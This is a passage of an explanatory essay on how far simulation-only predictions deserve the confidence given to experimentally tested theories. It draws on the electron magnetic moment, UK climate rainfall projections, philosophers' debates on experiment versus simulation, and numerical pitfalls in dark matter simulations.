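# How well supported predictions from computer simulation are, compared with experimentally tested theories

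## What a simulation-only prediction is, and what a tested theory is

A computer simulation is a program that works through a mathematical model step by step to approximate how the model behaves. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using the method just after the Second World War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), it has since become common, and in some areas indispensable, across the natural and social sciences and engineering. Scientists run simulations partly to predict things that nobody has observed, such as the climate of 2100 or the weather after a nuclear war. A simulation-only prediction is one that comes from running a computer model and that no one has tested directly.

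A tested theory is one whose consequences experimenters have compared with measurements, usually many times. A false theory would probably have failed some of those comparisons. Scientists place a great deal of confidence in tested theories. Philosophers and scientists in fields that depend on simulation-only predictions still debate whether those predictions deserve as much confidence.

The most exact comparison of theory with measurement so far concerns the electron. Every electron behaves as a tiny magnet, and physicists express the strength of the magnet as a pure number, g/2. Dirac's equation, the basic relativistic description of the electron, makes that number exactly 1. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, adds a correction of about one part in a thousand, in the form of a series:

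g/2 = 1 + C₂(α/π) + C₄(α/π)² + C₆(α/π)³ + C₈(α/π)⁴ + C₁₀(α/π)⁵ + … + small terms for other particles and forces

The fine-structure constant α, roughly 1/137, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Each further power of α/π is about 430 times smaller than the one before, so five terms are enough for today's measurements. The coefficients quickly become harder to calculate. C₂ is 1/2, but *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, 2025) reports that C₁₀ involves 12,672 Feynman diagrams, each representing a complicated integral.

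Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, held a single electron in a trap at a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero and measured its magnetic moment at eleven magnetic field strengths. They worked blind to earlier measurements and to the theoretical value. Their result was 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits, and it agrees with theory to about 0.7 parts in a trillion. The comparison could be about ten times more precise if physicists knew α better. The two best measurements of α, one with caesium atoms and one with rubidium, differ by more than five standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) uses the rubidium value and an updated calculation, and finds that theory and experiment differ by 0.36 ± 0.16 parts in a trillion. The disagreement over α is still unresolved,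 and the *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) includes a new measurement with strontium and ytterbium to find its cause.

By comparison, *Update to UKCP probabilistic projections* (Harris, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) gives official projections of English summer rainfall from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. If greenhouse gas emissions are high, the middle estimate for 2070–2089 is 29% less summer rain than in 1981–2000, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 54% less to 2% less. If emissions are low, the middle estimate is 15% less, and the range is 33% less to 3% more.

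Precision is only part of the difference, since a prediction with a wide range may still be well founded. Another difference is that experimenters have compared the predicted value for the electron with a measurement, which nobody can yet do for the predicted rainfall of 2080.

### From physics to a rainfall figure

A climate model starts from governing equations, the equations that a simulation solves approximately. The equations for air and sea water express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, laws that physicists had tested thoroughly before computers existed. No one can solve these equations exactly for a whole atmosphere, so modellers divide the air and the ocean into cells and calculate the flow of heat, water vapour and other quantities from each cell to the next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* gives the usual width of a cell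 in 2020 as about 150 km. At that width, about 23,000 columns of cells cover the globe, and about six cover England.

Modellers chop up time as well, typically into steps of half an hour. If heat enters a cell at a certain rate, the program assumes that the rate holds for the whole step:

new temperature ≈ old temperature + (rate of change × length of step)

Then it calculates the new rates and repeats. A run from 1850 to 2100 takes more than four million steps, and simulating a century can take a supercomputer weeks or months.

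The computer solves an approximation of the original equations that uses small steps and cells, and someone has to show that the approximation is close enough. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations accurately enough, for instance by shortening the steps or shrinking the cells to see whether the answer stops changing much. It also means looking for programming mistakes, which have affected the English rainfall figures. After the Met Office published an earlier version, a user noticed that the projected daily maximum, minimum and mean temperatures were inconsistent with one another. Harris and colleagues traced this to an indexing error that had put some data in the wrong month. They also found an error in the step that turns global results into local ones. They corrected both and improved the method in three other ways, and the dry end of the high-emissions range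 for England moved from 61% less rain to 54% less. A better statistical treatment of extreme rainfall generally made the dry end less dry, while correcting the local step generally made it drier, so the error corrections do not explain the shift.

Clouds pose a different problem because most are far smaller than a cell, so the equations for the flow between cells leave them out. Modellers represent them with a parameterisation, a simplified formula that stands in for processes too small or too complex for the model to compute. Such a formula might make cloud appear in a cell once its average humidity passes some threshold. No law of physics fixes the threshold, so modellers choose it, within reason. They often do this by calibration, also known as tuning, which means adjusting uncertain values until the output matches chosen observations. Whether such a match is good evidence for the model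 is disputed. Calibration changes the numbers in a formula but not the model structure, which is the choice of processes to include and the form of the equations for them, so a cloud formula may be well tuned and still have the wrong form.

The program needs a starting state, which gives the temperature, wind, humidity and other variables in every cell. It also needs the forcing, the outside influences on the climate's energy balance, such as greenhouse gases, volcanic particles and sunlight. For the past, modellers can take the forcing from observations. In the standard procedure, described in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), modelling groups around the world start their models in 1850 and run them to near the present under the same historical forcing.

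Climate scientists have to assume a path for future forcing, and a prediction conditional on that path is called a projection. The two sets of English figures are projections for two different paths. Scientists revise the paths from time to time, and Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* describes seven new ones for the next round of international model comparisons, with emissions data released on 1 September 2026. The *cmip7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme, which oversees the comparisons, says that the highest new path is lower than the highest in earlier sets, although warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the world followed it. A projection can therefore lose its practical interest because nobody expects its path any longer, even if the model has no fault.

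The simulation produces temperatures, winds and rainfall amounts for every cell. To get from there to "29% less", modellers average the rain over twenty summers and over England, and compare the result with the same average for 1981–2000. They use an ensemble rather than a single run. An ensemble is a set of simulations that differ in model, parameter values or starting conditions, and the choice of ensemble can change the result considerably. The Met Office's *UKCP18 Factsheet* (2019) compares two ensembles for the last decade of this century under high emissions. Fifteen variants of the Met Office's own model gave on average about 50% less summer rain in the UK, and thirteen models from elsewhere gave about 20% less. The percentiles of Harris and colleagues also depend on a statistical procedure that generates 3,000 possible futures to imitate a larger ensemble than is practical to run.

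Validation uses observations to check whether a model represents the real system well enough for its intended use. The same factsheet reports such a check for 1981–2000, in which both ensembles gave too much winter rain and the largest errors exceeded 100% of the observed amount. Whether errors of that size disqualify a model depends on its use. An engineer who needs the volume of water that will reach a reservoir could not use the raw output, but the errors might matter little to a scientist estimating average global warming. Philosophers call this standard adequacy for purpose, meaning that a model need only be good enough for a stated use, not accurate in every respect.

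### Why the line is not a sharp one

Philosophers argue over whether experiment is superior to simulation in principle, but in practice tested theories and simulations are mixed. Part of the electron's theoretical value, for example, also came from a computer. Physicists know the coefficients up to C₈ exactly, or to so many digits that the remaining error makes no difference. They know C₁₀ only from numerical integration, in which a program samples each integral at random points and averages the results.

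Two independent calculations of about half of the 12,672 diagrams gave 7.60 and 6.82, nearly five standard deviations apart. *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024) divided the sum into 389 parts and compared the calculations part by part. No single part was clearly wrong, but in 98 of them small differences went in the same direction and added up. When the group reran those 98 integrals with many more samples, its total fell from 7.60 to 6.80, in line with the rival calculation. The change moves the predicted g/2 by only about 5 parts in 100 trillion, less than half the uncertainty of the measurement, so it did not threaten the agreement with experiment. Still, the best-tested theory in physics needed verification in the same sense that a climate model does.

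Simulations differ greatly in how much testing they get. Weather and climate prediction show this clearly because, as Simpson and colleagues point out, they rely largely on similar models and similar physics. Forecasters can check a prediction of tomorrow's rain the next day, which gives them more than 3,600 checks in ten years. Each check may expose a fault that modellers can then repair, and forecasts have improved markedly over recent decades as a result. A prediction of average summer rainfall for 2070–2089 can be fully checked only once, after the summer of 2089.

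Scientists can partly check a projection sooner by comparing the trend so far with the simulated trend, but this is slow and the results can be unclear. The climate varies even without any change in forcing, and this variation can look like a trend for decades. Good records are often short; satellite records go back little more than 45 years. Climate is also about how often each kind of weather occurs, so a single season proves little. One very wet English summer in 2080 would not refute a projection of drier summers, because the Met Office projects that individual wet summers will become only slightly less likely. Because they lack direct checks, climate scientists have relied more than forecasters on testing the separate physical processes in their models.

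Simulations also differ in where they start. Climate models take their core from established equations, while other simulations have no such theory behind them and start from assumed rules of behaviour. In the best-known example, from 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling placed squares of two colours on a chessboard and gave each a preference for neighbours of its own colour. Even mild preferences left the board segregated after several rounds. No experiment had established this rule, which Schelling assumed in order to see what would result. Climate models also contain some looser assumptions, because they combine well-tested equations for the movement of air with much looser formulas for clouds.

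A simulation can have several kinds of support. Its governing equations may belong to a theory that has passed experiments elsewhere. Its output may fit past data, whether or not modellers used those data to tune it. It may also predict accurately under conditions unlike those it was tuned for, and models from different groups may agree with one another. Finally, people may eventually be able to compare the prediction with what happened. Engineers and chemists can often make this comparison sooner by running an experiment and having modellers submit their predictions before they see the result. Nobody wants a nuclear winter to happen, so predictions of one have to rest on the other kinds of support.

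## Arguments that experiments support conclusions better than simulations, and the replies

Many scientists regard an experiment as better evidence than a simulation, whatever the subject. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, quotes the biologist Steven Peck, who reported that some ecologists and evolutionary biologists view simulation "with suspicion and even contempt". If experiments are better in principle, every prediction supported only by simulation has a weakness that improving the model cannot remove. Philosophers have proposed several explanations of this weakness.

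### Drawing out assumptions

The oldest objection is that a simulation can only produce what its makers put into it. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon states it in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) as "a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it". Simon agreed, but argued that people still learn new things from simulations, because someone can hold correct assumptions, such as the equations of the atmosphere, without knowing what follows from them.

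Simon thought simulation could help even with systems that scientists understand poorly, because a prediction usually concerns only a few features of a system. The model needs to include only the inner structure that affects those features. For example, scientists knew a great deal about how matter behaves in bulk before they knew anything about molecules.

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, develops the same thought into a full account, on which a simulation simply is an argument, with premises and a conclusion. His example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling on a thread and swings like a pendulum. If we ignore friction and pushes, a simple program for it repeats two rules:

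new angle = old angle + Δt × old speed

new speed = old speed − Δt × (g/l) × sin(old angle)

Here Δt is the length of a time step, g the strength of gravity and l the length of the thread. Suppose the thread is a metre long, the gum starts at rest at an angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and each step lasts a tenth of a second. After one step the angle is still 0.2 and the speed is −0.195 radians per second, where the minus sign means the gum is swinging back towards the middle. After two steps the angle is 0.181.

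In Beisbart's reconstruction, the premises are the starting angle, the starting speed and the two rules, and the conclusion is the list of later angles. The conclusion follows from the premises by deduction, except that computers round their numbers, so Beisbart concludes only that the real angles are approximately the printed ones. Scientists may rely on the result if the premises are true and support the conclusion. Here the premises are not quite true, because the rules treat each rate as constant for a whole step, as a climate model's rules do. The correct angle after two tenths of a second is 0.162. With steps half as long, the rules give 0.171, which is closer.

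A climate projection is an argument of the same form, but with far more premises. Some state the conservation of energy and momentum, and others give a formula for clouds or a path of emissions. The argument supports a rainfall figure for 2080 only if the premises, taken together, are close enough to the truth.

Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, uses this account to explain what an experiment can do that a simulation cannot. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, a medium that many physicists then believed in. They needed assumptions to interpret their apparatus, but those assumptions did not determine what they would see, and physicists came to take the result as refuting that motion. Anyone who simulated the apparatus would have to assume either that the Earth moves through the ether or that it does not,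 and the output would follow from that choice. Beisbart calls this over-control, and concludes that a simulation alone cannot refute a set of assumptions as an experiment can. A simulated result that contradicts a hypothesis counts against it only if the model has independent support.

One might object that experimenters, too, often know the laws that determine their results. A physicist may know the equations of fluid flow but be unable to solve them for a difficult case, and so run an experiment to see what the fluid does. Beisbart replies that the physicist could run the same experiment without knowing the equations, whereas a programmer could not simulate the flow without them.

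The support for a simulation depends on more than the theory behind it. Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, points out that turning a theory into a working program adds a great deal, including approximations, analogies and older code. Scientists judge these additions separately from the theory, and when a simulated prediction fails, they usually revise the program. If the program reproduces many known effects, that is some evidence that the model resembles the world, beyond any support the theory gives it.

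The philosopher and historian of economics Mary Morgan argued that a model can surprise the person who built it, but only an experiment can confound, by producing behaviour that the experimenter's whole theory cannot account for. Parke answers with cases of simulations that baffled their makers. In one, researchers used a program called Avida, in which "digital organisms" copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing resources. They wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested each new mutant in a separate environment and killed it if the mutation was beneficial. The population kept adapting because the organisms had evolved a way to detect the test environment's inputs, and performed worse whenever they met them.

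Parke concedes that experiments are arguably much better for finding hidden molecular mechanisms. Barbara McClintock was studying the mottled patterns of maize when she discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Geneticists had believed that genes stay in place, so if they had programmed a maize plant, its genes would have been fixed. Her discovery came from a mechanism no one had thought to write down, unlike the surprise in Avida, which came from rules its programmers had written.

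### Sharing material with the target

Philosophers use "target" to mean the thing a scientist wants to learn about. Morgan and the philosopher Francesco Guala argue that experiments support conclusions better because the thing in the laboratory and the target are made of the same stuff, whereas a computer model has only an abstract, formal likeness to its target. Morgan's slogan was that "ontological equivalence provides epistemological power". Morgan and Guala take their examples from economics and psychology, where experimenters study people to learn about people.

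Critics reply that experimenters rarely study the whole of their target. Ernest Rutherford drew conclusions about all atoms from experiments on a few pieces of metal, so he had to assume that the gold in the laboratory was like other gold, and like lead and hydrogen, in the relevant ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that experiments and simulations both require a substantial argument to get from the system studied to the target. It also reports the philosopher Wendy Parker's view that what matters is relevant similarity, which may be material or formal. Shared material can be irrelevant. Living things and petroleum both consist largely of carbon and hydrogen, as Roush remarks, but that similarity doesn't make petroleum useful for learning about mice.

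Parke shows that the material may contribute little even in a real experiment. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell, and his group has watched them evolve ever since. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of the populations had risen about a hundredfold. The researchers inferred that mutation rates might rise by the same mechanism in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. This inference does rest on similarity of material, since the bacteria are the same or closely related.

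The group also found that cell size increased in jumps. In one population, average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, rose by more than a quarter in the next hundred, and then stayed level for another 300. The researchers suggested that rare beneficial mutations, each spreading quickly through the population, caused the jumps, and that the same process might explain sudden changes in the fossil record. Those fossils could come from almost any kind of organism, but the inference depends on a constant environment and rare beneficial mutations, not on what the organisms are made of. The experiment therefore supports one conclusion because of what the bacteria are made of, and another because of a pattern that a computer model could share.

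Some simulations also support conclusions better than any experiment scientists can actually do. Parker and the philosopher Eric Winsberg mention the weather and black holes, where scientists might learn less from a physical model in a laboratory than from a computer simulation, even if the physical model shares more material with the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a good simulation of the solar system may represent the planets' orbits better than any experiment. In Parke's example, chemists know enough about bonding to calculate how replacing one atom in a familiar molecule, for instance in the backbone of DNA, changes the molecule's angles, and carrying out the replacement would not help them answer that question better.

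Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, also tries to remove the contrast by arguing that a simulation study is itself a material experiment on the programmed computer. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2008), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, argue that a simulation informs us about its target because of what the computer's states represent, not because of the computer's physical nature. Beisbart objects that most people who run simulations don't observe the hardware. They may send a job to a network and never find out which machine ran it. Even if Parker is right, an experiment on a computer primarily provides evidence about that computer, and a climate scientist would still need the usual reasons for thinking that the atmosphere behaves the same way.

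These replies refute the claim that shared material always makes an experiment better. They do not show that experiments have no advantage, because, as Roush points out, the black hole and weather cases compare a good simulation with the poor experiments that are feasible, rather than with a good experiment on the same question.

### Leaving causes unmodelled

Guala also described what he called black-boxing. An experimenter can work on real gold without knowing how gold works, because the sample will behave like other gold whatever the reason, whereas a simulator has to write down how gold works. Roush thinks this gives experiments their advantage, but she rejects Guala's view that shared material explains it.

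She compares an experimenter and a simulator who differ only in method. Not every experiment supports its conclusion better than every simulation does, since a novice may do a bad experiment on a hard problem while an expert simulates an easy one. The two investigators must therefore address the same definite question about the actual world, be equally skilled, and have all the equipment and computing power they need. Most importantly, they must start with the same background knowledge.

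Her test case is the scattering of alpha particles in the years around 1910. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired these particles at thin gold foil and recorded where they landed on a screen that glowed when hit. The question was what pattern the particles would make. Physicists knew that an alpha particle is a helium atom without its electrons, with a charge of +2 and thousands of times the mass of an electron. They also knew that atoms are electrically neutral and contain electrons, so atoms had to contain positive charge as well. They did not know an atom's radius, the exact number of its electrons, or where its positive charge was. In the leading model, J. J. Thomson's, the positive charge was spread evenly through the atom.

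Geiger and Marsden found that some of the alpha particles they fired at a thin foil bounced almost straight back. To interpret this result, they had to know that atoms were scattering the particles, which the thinness of the foil helped to ensure, but they did not have to know how an atom is built.

Suppose a simulator in 1910 had a modern computer and the same knowledge. She could program alpha particles with the right mass and charge, and make them respond to other charges according to the known law of electric force. But to calculate how the foil deflected them, she would also have to give its atoms a structure. If she picked one at random, the output would mean nothing. She could sensibly run one simulation with Thomson's atom and another with a small, dense nucleus. But Thomson and Rutherford did the equivalent with pencil and paper, and their calculations showed only what would happen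 if atoms were built in one way or the other. She could also program in the correct scattering pattern, but she would have to take it from Geiger and Marsden's experiments.

Someone in a later decade could simulate Geiger and Marsden's experiment correctly, because by then other experiments had established that atoms have nuclei. But this simulator would know more than Geiger and Marsden did, so the comparison would no longer be fair. Roush concludes that simulation is "always one step behind", in that the simulator needs more background knowledge than the experimenter to answer the same question.

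The experiment's advantage is narrower than textbook accounts suggest, because it settled how alpha particles scatter from gold but not, by itself, how atoms are built. Thomson's model also allowed particles to bounce back if atoms were extremely small, and no one had yet measured their radius. Physicists largely ignored Rutherford's 1911 paper on the nucleus at first, and he won them over only by deriving and testing further predictions.

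Roush states two conditions for the superiority of experiment:

1. The answer depends on some feature of the world that is unknown, and that no one needs to know in order to see that the experiment answers the question.
2. The sample and the target belong to the same kind, and things of that kind are alike in the unknown feature.

The second condition takes the place of shared material. All gold atoms could contain the same amount of positive charge but have it arranged differently in different atoms. Experimenters could generalise from their foil because they had good reason to think that gold atoms are alike in all their own properties, including undiscovered ones. Manufactured goods can also meet the condition. Someone who tests four tyres of one model learns how the rest will grip a dry road, even if the rubber's composition is a trade secret, because the factory makes them all the same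 way. Human beings often don't meet it. Researchers running a drug trial cannot assume that every human liver reacts alike, so they have to choose a narrower group, such as men between 40 and 55 without hepatitis, and can generalise safely only to that group.

An experiment loses its advantage over a simulation if the simulator already knows everything that affects the answer, because she can write it into the program and get the result that the experiment would have given. At most, the experiment could then confirm that she knows everything relevant. So anyone who trusts a simulation to answer a question about the world must believe that scientists already know enough about what determines the answer.

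Most real cases lie between the gold foil and the fully understood system. Roush discusses the folding of proteins, long chain molecules that crumple into a definite shape. When she wrote, no experiment could follow the atoms of a fast-folding protein through the intermediate stages. Simulators calculated the motion from Newton's laws, using estimates of the forces between the atoms, and compared the output with measurable quantities such as the speed of folding and the final shape. Each match gave them more reason to trust the simulated stages that no one had observed. Yet they had to invent terms for effects such as hydrogen bonding and hope that these terms matched the real effects closely enough. An experimenter who could watch the atoms would need no such terms, because the real forces would already be acting in the protein.

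Parke and Roush disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Parke denies that the label "experiment" is a general guide to the quality of evidence, but she accepts that experiments tend to be better when scientists know very little about the target. Roush argues that experiments have a general advantage, but accepts that it is absent when scientists know enough. For both, the judgement of a particular simulation depends on how much of what matters is still unknown. Roush's account has the merit of explaining why ignorance hurts the simulator more than the experimenter.

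### Simulations in place of measurements

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued that if experiments in particle physics and astrophysics count as measurement, the output of some simulations should too. In those experiments, an instrument records signals, and much of the remaining work consists of feeding values into models and calculating the results. Anyone who disagrees with her seems forced to say that much of physics does not measure anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that her argument may apply only where conventional experiments cannot reach the thing of interest, such as a star or a subatomic particle.

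Mättig (2021), in *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy*, examines one of Morrison's own cases, the discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider. The collider smashes protons together, and each of its experiments also simulates about 20 billion collisions a year. Physicists found the Higgs boson as an excess of events at a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts, about 133 times the mass of a proton, both in collisions that produced two photons and in collisions that produced four electrons. They used simulations to correct the counts for events the detector had missed and for other processes that look similar, then compared the corrected figure with the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles.

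Simulation is indispensable here, as Morrison said. But Mättig stresses that the original count of events assumes nothing about the Standard Model, so it could have contradicted the theory. He adds that physicists trust the simulated corrections because they have checked each of them against measurements. He ranks measurement higher because simulation gets its credibility from it. He counts observations of nature, such as those made with a telescope, as measurements, so his argument does not require anyone to have intervened in the system. On this view, a century of thermometer readings ranks above a simulation of the same century's climate.

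Mättig accepts that a simulation can sometimes replace an experiment, but he derives seven requirements that it must meet first, and even meeting all seven is not sufficient. A simulation that matches measurements at one energy, for example, has only what he calls local validation. Before scientists can trust it, it needs global validation, which means many successful checks throughout the range of conditions in which they want to use it. Mättig thinks the requirements also apply to systems that no one can experiment on directly. A model of the climate in 2080 cannot easily meet the requirement of global validation, because all the checks come from past and present climates.

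### When no experiment is possible

Roush says the decisive experiment cannot be done on climate, because the result would come too late, or on nuclear weapons, because of test-ban treaties. Her argument still applies to both, since it concerns what an experiment would show if someone could do it. If there were a few hundred copies of the Earth on which emissions stayed high until 2089, their inhabitants could average their measurements of summer rainfall in England without understanding clouds, because real clouds would form on every copy. Climate modellers have one Earth and cannot wait, so they have to write down a formula for clouds and for everything else that affects the answer, and they may have left something out.

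Experiments on parts of the system remain possible, but Roush's second condition limits what they can show. A physicist can make a cloud of real water droplets in a chamber, but needs separate evidence that it resembles a cloud over the Atlantic in the ways that affect rainfall. Roush also warns against deciding too quickly that an experiment is impossible. Michelson and Morley could not move the Earth relative to the Sun, but they found a way to test for the ether without doing so.

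Predictions that rest only on simulation can therefore deserve different levels of confidence. The positions of the planets in 2080 and English summer rainfall around that year are both predicted by simulation alone. Astronomers know the law of gravity and the other things that matter for the planets over so short a time, so by Roush's reasoning they lose almost nothing by having only a simulation. For the rainfall, the Met Office's model and models from elsewhere gave widely different results, although all of them start from the same laws. At least part of the difference probably comes from processes that modellers do not yet know how to represent, but for which an experimenter would not have needed a formula.

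## How much support a simulation takes from the tested theory inside it

A tested theory supports a simulated result only through further steps, and any of these steps can go wrong while the theory remains true. The support for the theory therefore doesn't carry over in full to whatever people calculate from it. Projections of English rainfall, for example, deserve less confidence than predictions of the planets' positions, even though both are calculated from tested theories.

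For rainfall, these steps include the parameterisations, the numerical solution and the inputs. Modellers also simplify the equations. Many global models, for example, assume that air pressure at any height exactly balances the weight of the air above, which is nearly right across a large weather system but wrong inside a thunderstorm.

### What can get lost between theory and result

The philosopher Eric Winsberg calls this kind of reasoning downward, motley and autonomous. It is downward because scientists start from an accepted theory and work down to a particular case. Winsberg argued that this step needs its own justification in simulation, whereas philosophers had mostly treated it as deduction, which needs none. The reasoning is motley because it combines theory with approximations, computing tricks and sometimes assumptions that contradict the theory. One of his examples, according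 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is artificial viscosity. The programmer treats a fluid as much stickier than it is, so that a shock wave far thinner than a grid cell spreads over several cells, where the program can handle it. The reasoning is autonomous because scientists cannot justify the result entirely by comparing it with observations, whose scarcity is often why they simulate.

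Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, reply that ordinary modelling has the same features. Physicists who work with pencil and paper also leave things out and add fudge factors, for instance when they treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Frigg and Reiss also deny that building a model in this way is enough to make its results trustworthy. Real business cycle models, which economists use to explain booms and slumps, start from an established theory of markets in equilibrium and contain many approximations, yet few people regard the simpler versions as reliable.

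Both sides of the debate over whether simulation is philosophically new agree that a good theory gives a model part of its credibility. They also agree that scientists have to transform the theory's equations to make them computable, and that the model may lose that credibility as a result. Frigg and Reiss note that some transformations even produce a problem whose solution never converges, however small the grid cells are.

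Tested theories need additional assumptions too, as the prediction of the electron's magnetism did. But Fan and colleagues measured the predicted number itself, which checked every step behind it at once. A serious mistake in any step would almost certainly have made the prediction and the measurement disagree, unless another mistake cancelled it. When a prediction fails such a test, scientists cannot tell from the failure alone which assumption was wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A successful prediction still supports all the assumptions behind it. A simulation-only prediction has had no such test, so scientists have to judge each step separately.

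### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose a model predicts that English summers in the 2080s will be drier than today's, and that the argument for the prediction has four independent links:

| Link | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| The theory is true, or close enough | 0.999 |
| The formulas for unresolved processes are good enough | 0.8 |
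| The program solves its equations accurately enough | 0.95 |
| The inputs are accurate enough | 0.9 |

The probability that all four hold is the product:

0.999 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68

More experiments on the theory would barely raise the product. Even if the theory were certain, the product would still be 0.68 to two decimal places. Raising the second link from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase it to 0.77.

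A prediction can also be right when a link is broken, because two errors cancel or by luck. If the chance of that is 0.1, the probability that the prediction is true becomes

0.683 + (0.317 × 0.1) ≈ 0.715

Now suppose someone tests the prediction directly. The test isn't perfect, because a few wet summers could hide a real drying trend or a few dry ones could imitate it. Say that the prediction passes with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. If it passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

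(0.95 × 0.715) / (0.95 × 0.715 + 0.1 × 0.285) ≈ 0.96

One decent test of the result adds far more support than any amount of further work on the theory could. Most of this gain comes from the low chance, 0.1, that a false prediction would pass the test. If that chance were one half, passing would raise the probability only to about 0.83. Parker, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, therefore wants modellers to ask how likely the simulation was to give its result if the hypothesis were false. She complains that too much model evaluation consists of putting simulation output and observations side by side.

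The links may not be independent. A careless team might get both the cloud formulas and the program wrong. If failures tend to occur together like this, the chance that every link holds is higher than the product of their probabilities, but it can't exceed 0.8, the probability of the weakest link. The chance is lowest if the failures never coincide, when it equals 1 minus the sum of the four failure probabilities, or about 0.65. With the same allowance for luck and the same successful test, the final figure would lie between about 0.95 and 0.98, so dependence among the links changes little here. Dependence between the model and the test can matter much more. If modellers had tuned the model to the observations used in the test, a false prediction could pass far more often than one time in ten.

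### Checking that the program solves its equations

Engineers have systematic ways to check the numerical link. They look for programming mistakes (code verification) and check whether the cells and steps are small enough (solution verification).

One method is to run the program on a problem whose answer is already known. Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007), in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, list the Sedov explosion, a sudden release of energy at one point in a uniform gas, among the standard tests for programs that simulate fluid flow. For a very strong explosion, the equations can be solved exactly, and the radius of the blast wave follows a simple rule:

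radius ∝ time^(2/5)

The wave should travel four times as far in 32 times the time. If the simulated wave spreads at a different rate, either the program contains a mistake or its cells are too coarse. But known solutions exist mainly for simple cases, and scientists often use simulation because their problem has no known solution.

They then rely on shrinking the cells or the steps, which is called grid refinement. Beisbart's swinging piece of gum shows how this can lead to the true answer. With steps of a tenth, a twentieth and a fortieth of a second, the two rules give angles of 0.1805, 0.1709 and 0.1664 after two tenths of a second. The answer changes by 0.0096 and then by 0.0045, so the second change is about half the first. If the changes keep halving, the later ones will add up to about another 0.0045, giving a final answer of 0.162. This is the correct angle, and someone could find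 it this way without already knowing it.

Refining the grid is harder for a climate model. Halving the width of the cells quadruples the number of columns and usually requires time steps half as long, so the run takes about eight times as much computation. A cloud formula that suits 150 km cells may not suit 75 km cells, and replacing it changes the equations as well as the grid.

Winsberg doubts that verification and validation can be separated in practice. Modellers sometimes choose their equations so that errors from the grid cancel out, and then judge the model and the calculation together by whether the results match known facts. Frigg and Reiss accept that scientists often work like this, but they think verification and validation are still worth considering separately. The results may match the facts because a mistake in the model and a mistake in the calculation offset each other,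 which might not happen in the new conditions people want to predict.

### The vanishing clumps of dark matter

Simulations of dark matter show that refinement can mislead even when the theory is excellent. In standard cosmology, dark matter is the unseen material that makes up most of the mass of galaxies. It gathers into huge clumps called haloes, and smaller clumps orbit inside the larger ones. Simulations represent it as particles that attract one another by gravity. In the widely used Millennium simulation, each particle stood for roughly a billion times the mass of the Sun. A simulation that leaves out gas and stars needs no formula for anything like clouds, so most of the doubt concerns the numerical methods.

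Before 1997, simulated haloes contained almost no smaller clumps. Simulations with more particles then produced many, and astronomers grew more confident in the count as several studies found that it stopped changing for clumps of more than 50 to 100 particles. Yet about 13% of the simulated clumps still broke up every billion years. Because the count had settled, it seemed that the host halo's gravity really did tear the larger clumps apart.

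van den Bosch and Ogiya (2018), in *Dark Matter Substructure in Numerical Simulations*, tested this by simulating one clump at a time. They put each clump on an orbit around a smooth, unchanging host a thousand times heavier, and followed it for more than 60 billion years, over four times the age of the universe. The set-up was deliberately unrealistic because they wanted to isolate the effects of the numerical choices. No exact solution exists for a clump that gradually loses its outer layers, so they could check their runs only against one another.

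The choices of particle number and softening length mattered most. The softening length is the distance below which the program weakens the gravity between two particles. Programmers soften gravity because each particle represents matter that is spread out, and two particles that came very close would otherwise fling each other away. Too much softening makes the clump's centre too loosely bound.

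With 100,000 particles and a standard softening length, two different programs produced the same result: a clump orbiting a tenth of the way out to the host's edge broke up after about 13 billion years. The researchers then ran more than 200 simulations of the same orbit with different settings, using ten random arrangements of the particles for each. In their best run, which had ten million particles and a softening length 0.003 times the size of the clump's inner region, a bound remnant survived, so the numerical settings had caused the breakup in both programs. A million particles with the same softening gave results close to the best run. When the researchers increased the softening length to 0.03 times the size of the inner region, the clump broke up after about 9 billion years, and at 0.1 it lasted only about 5 billion.

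The researchers also found that chance differences could grow. If a clump loses slightly more mass than average, what remains expands, and the host then strips it more easily. Ten runs with 30,000 particles on a wider orbit differed only in their random starting arrangement. Some clumps survived for more than 60 billion years, while others broke up in just under 14 billion.

Ordinary refinement had missed the problem because simulators usually increase the number of particles and reduce the softening length together, according to a standard rule. Along that path the results change so slowly that they seem to have settled. van den Bosch and Ogiya therefore proposed stricter tests. One of them accepts a clump only while the number of particles still bound to it satisfies

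N > 80 × N₀^0.2

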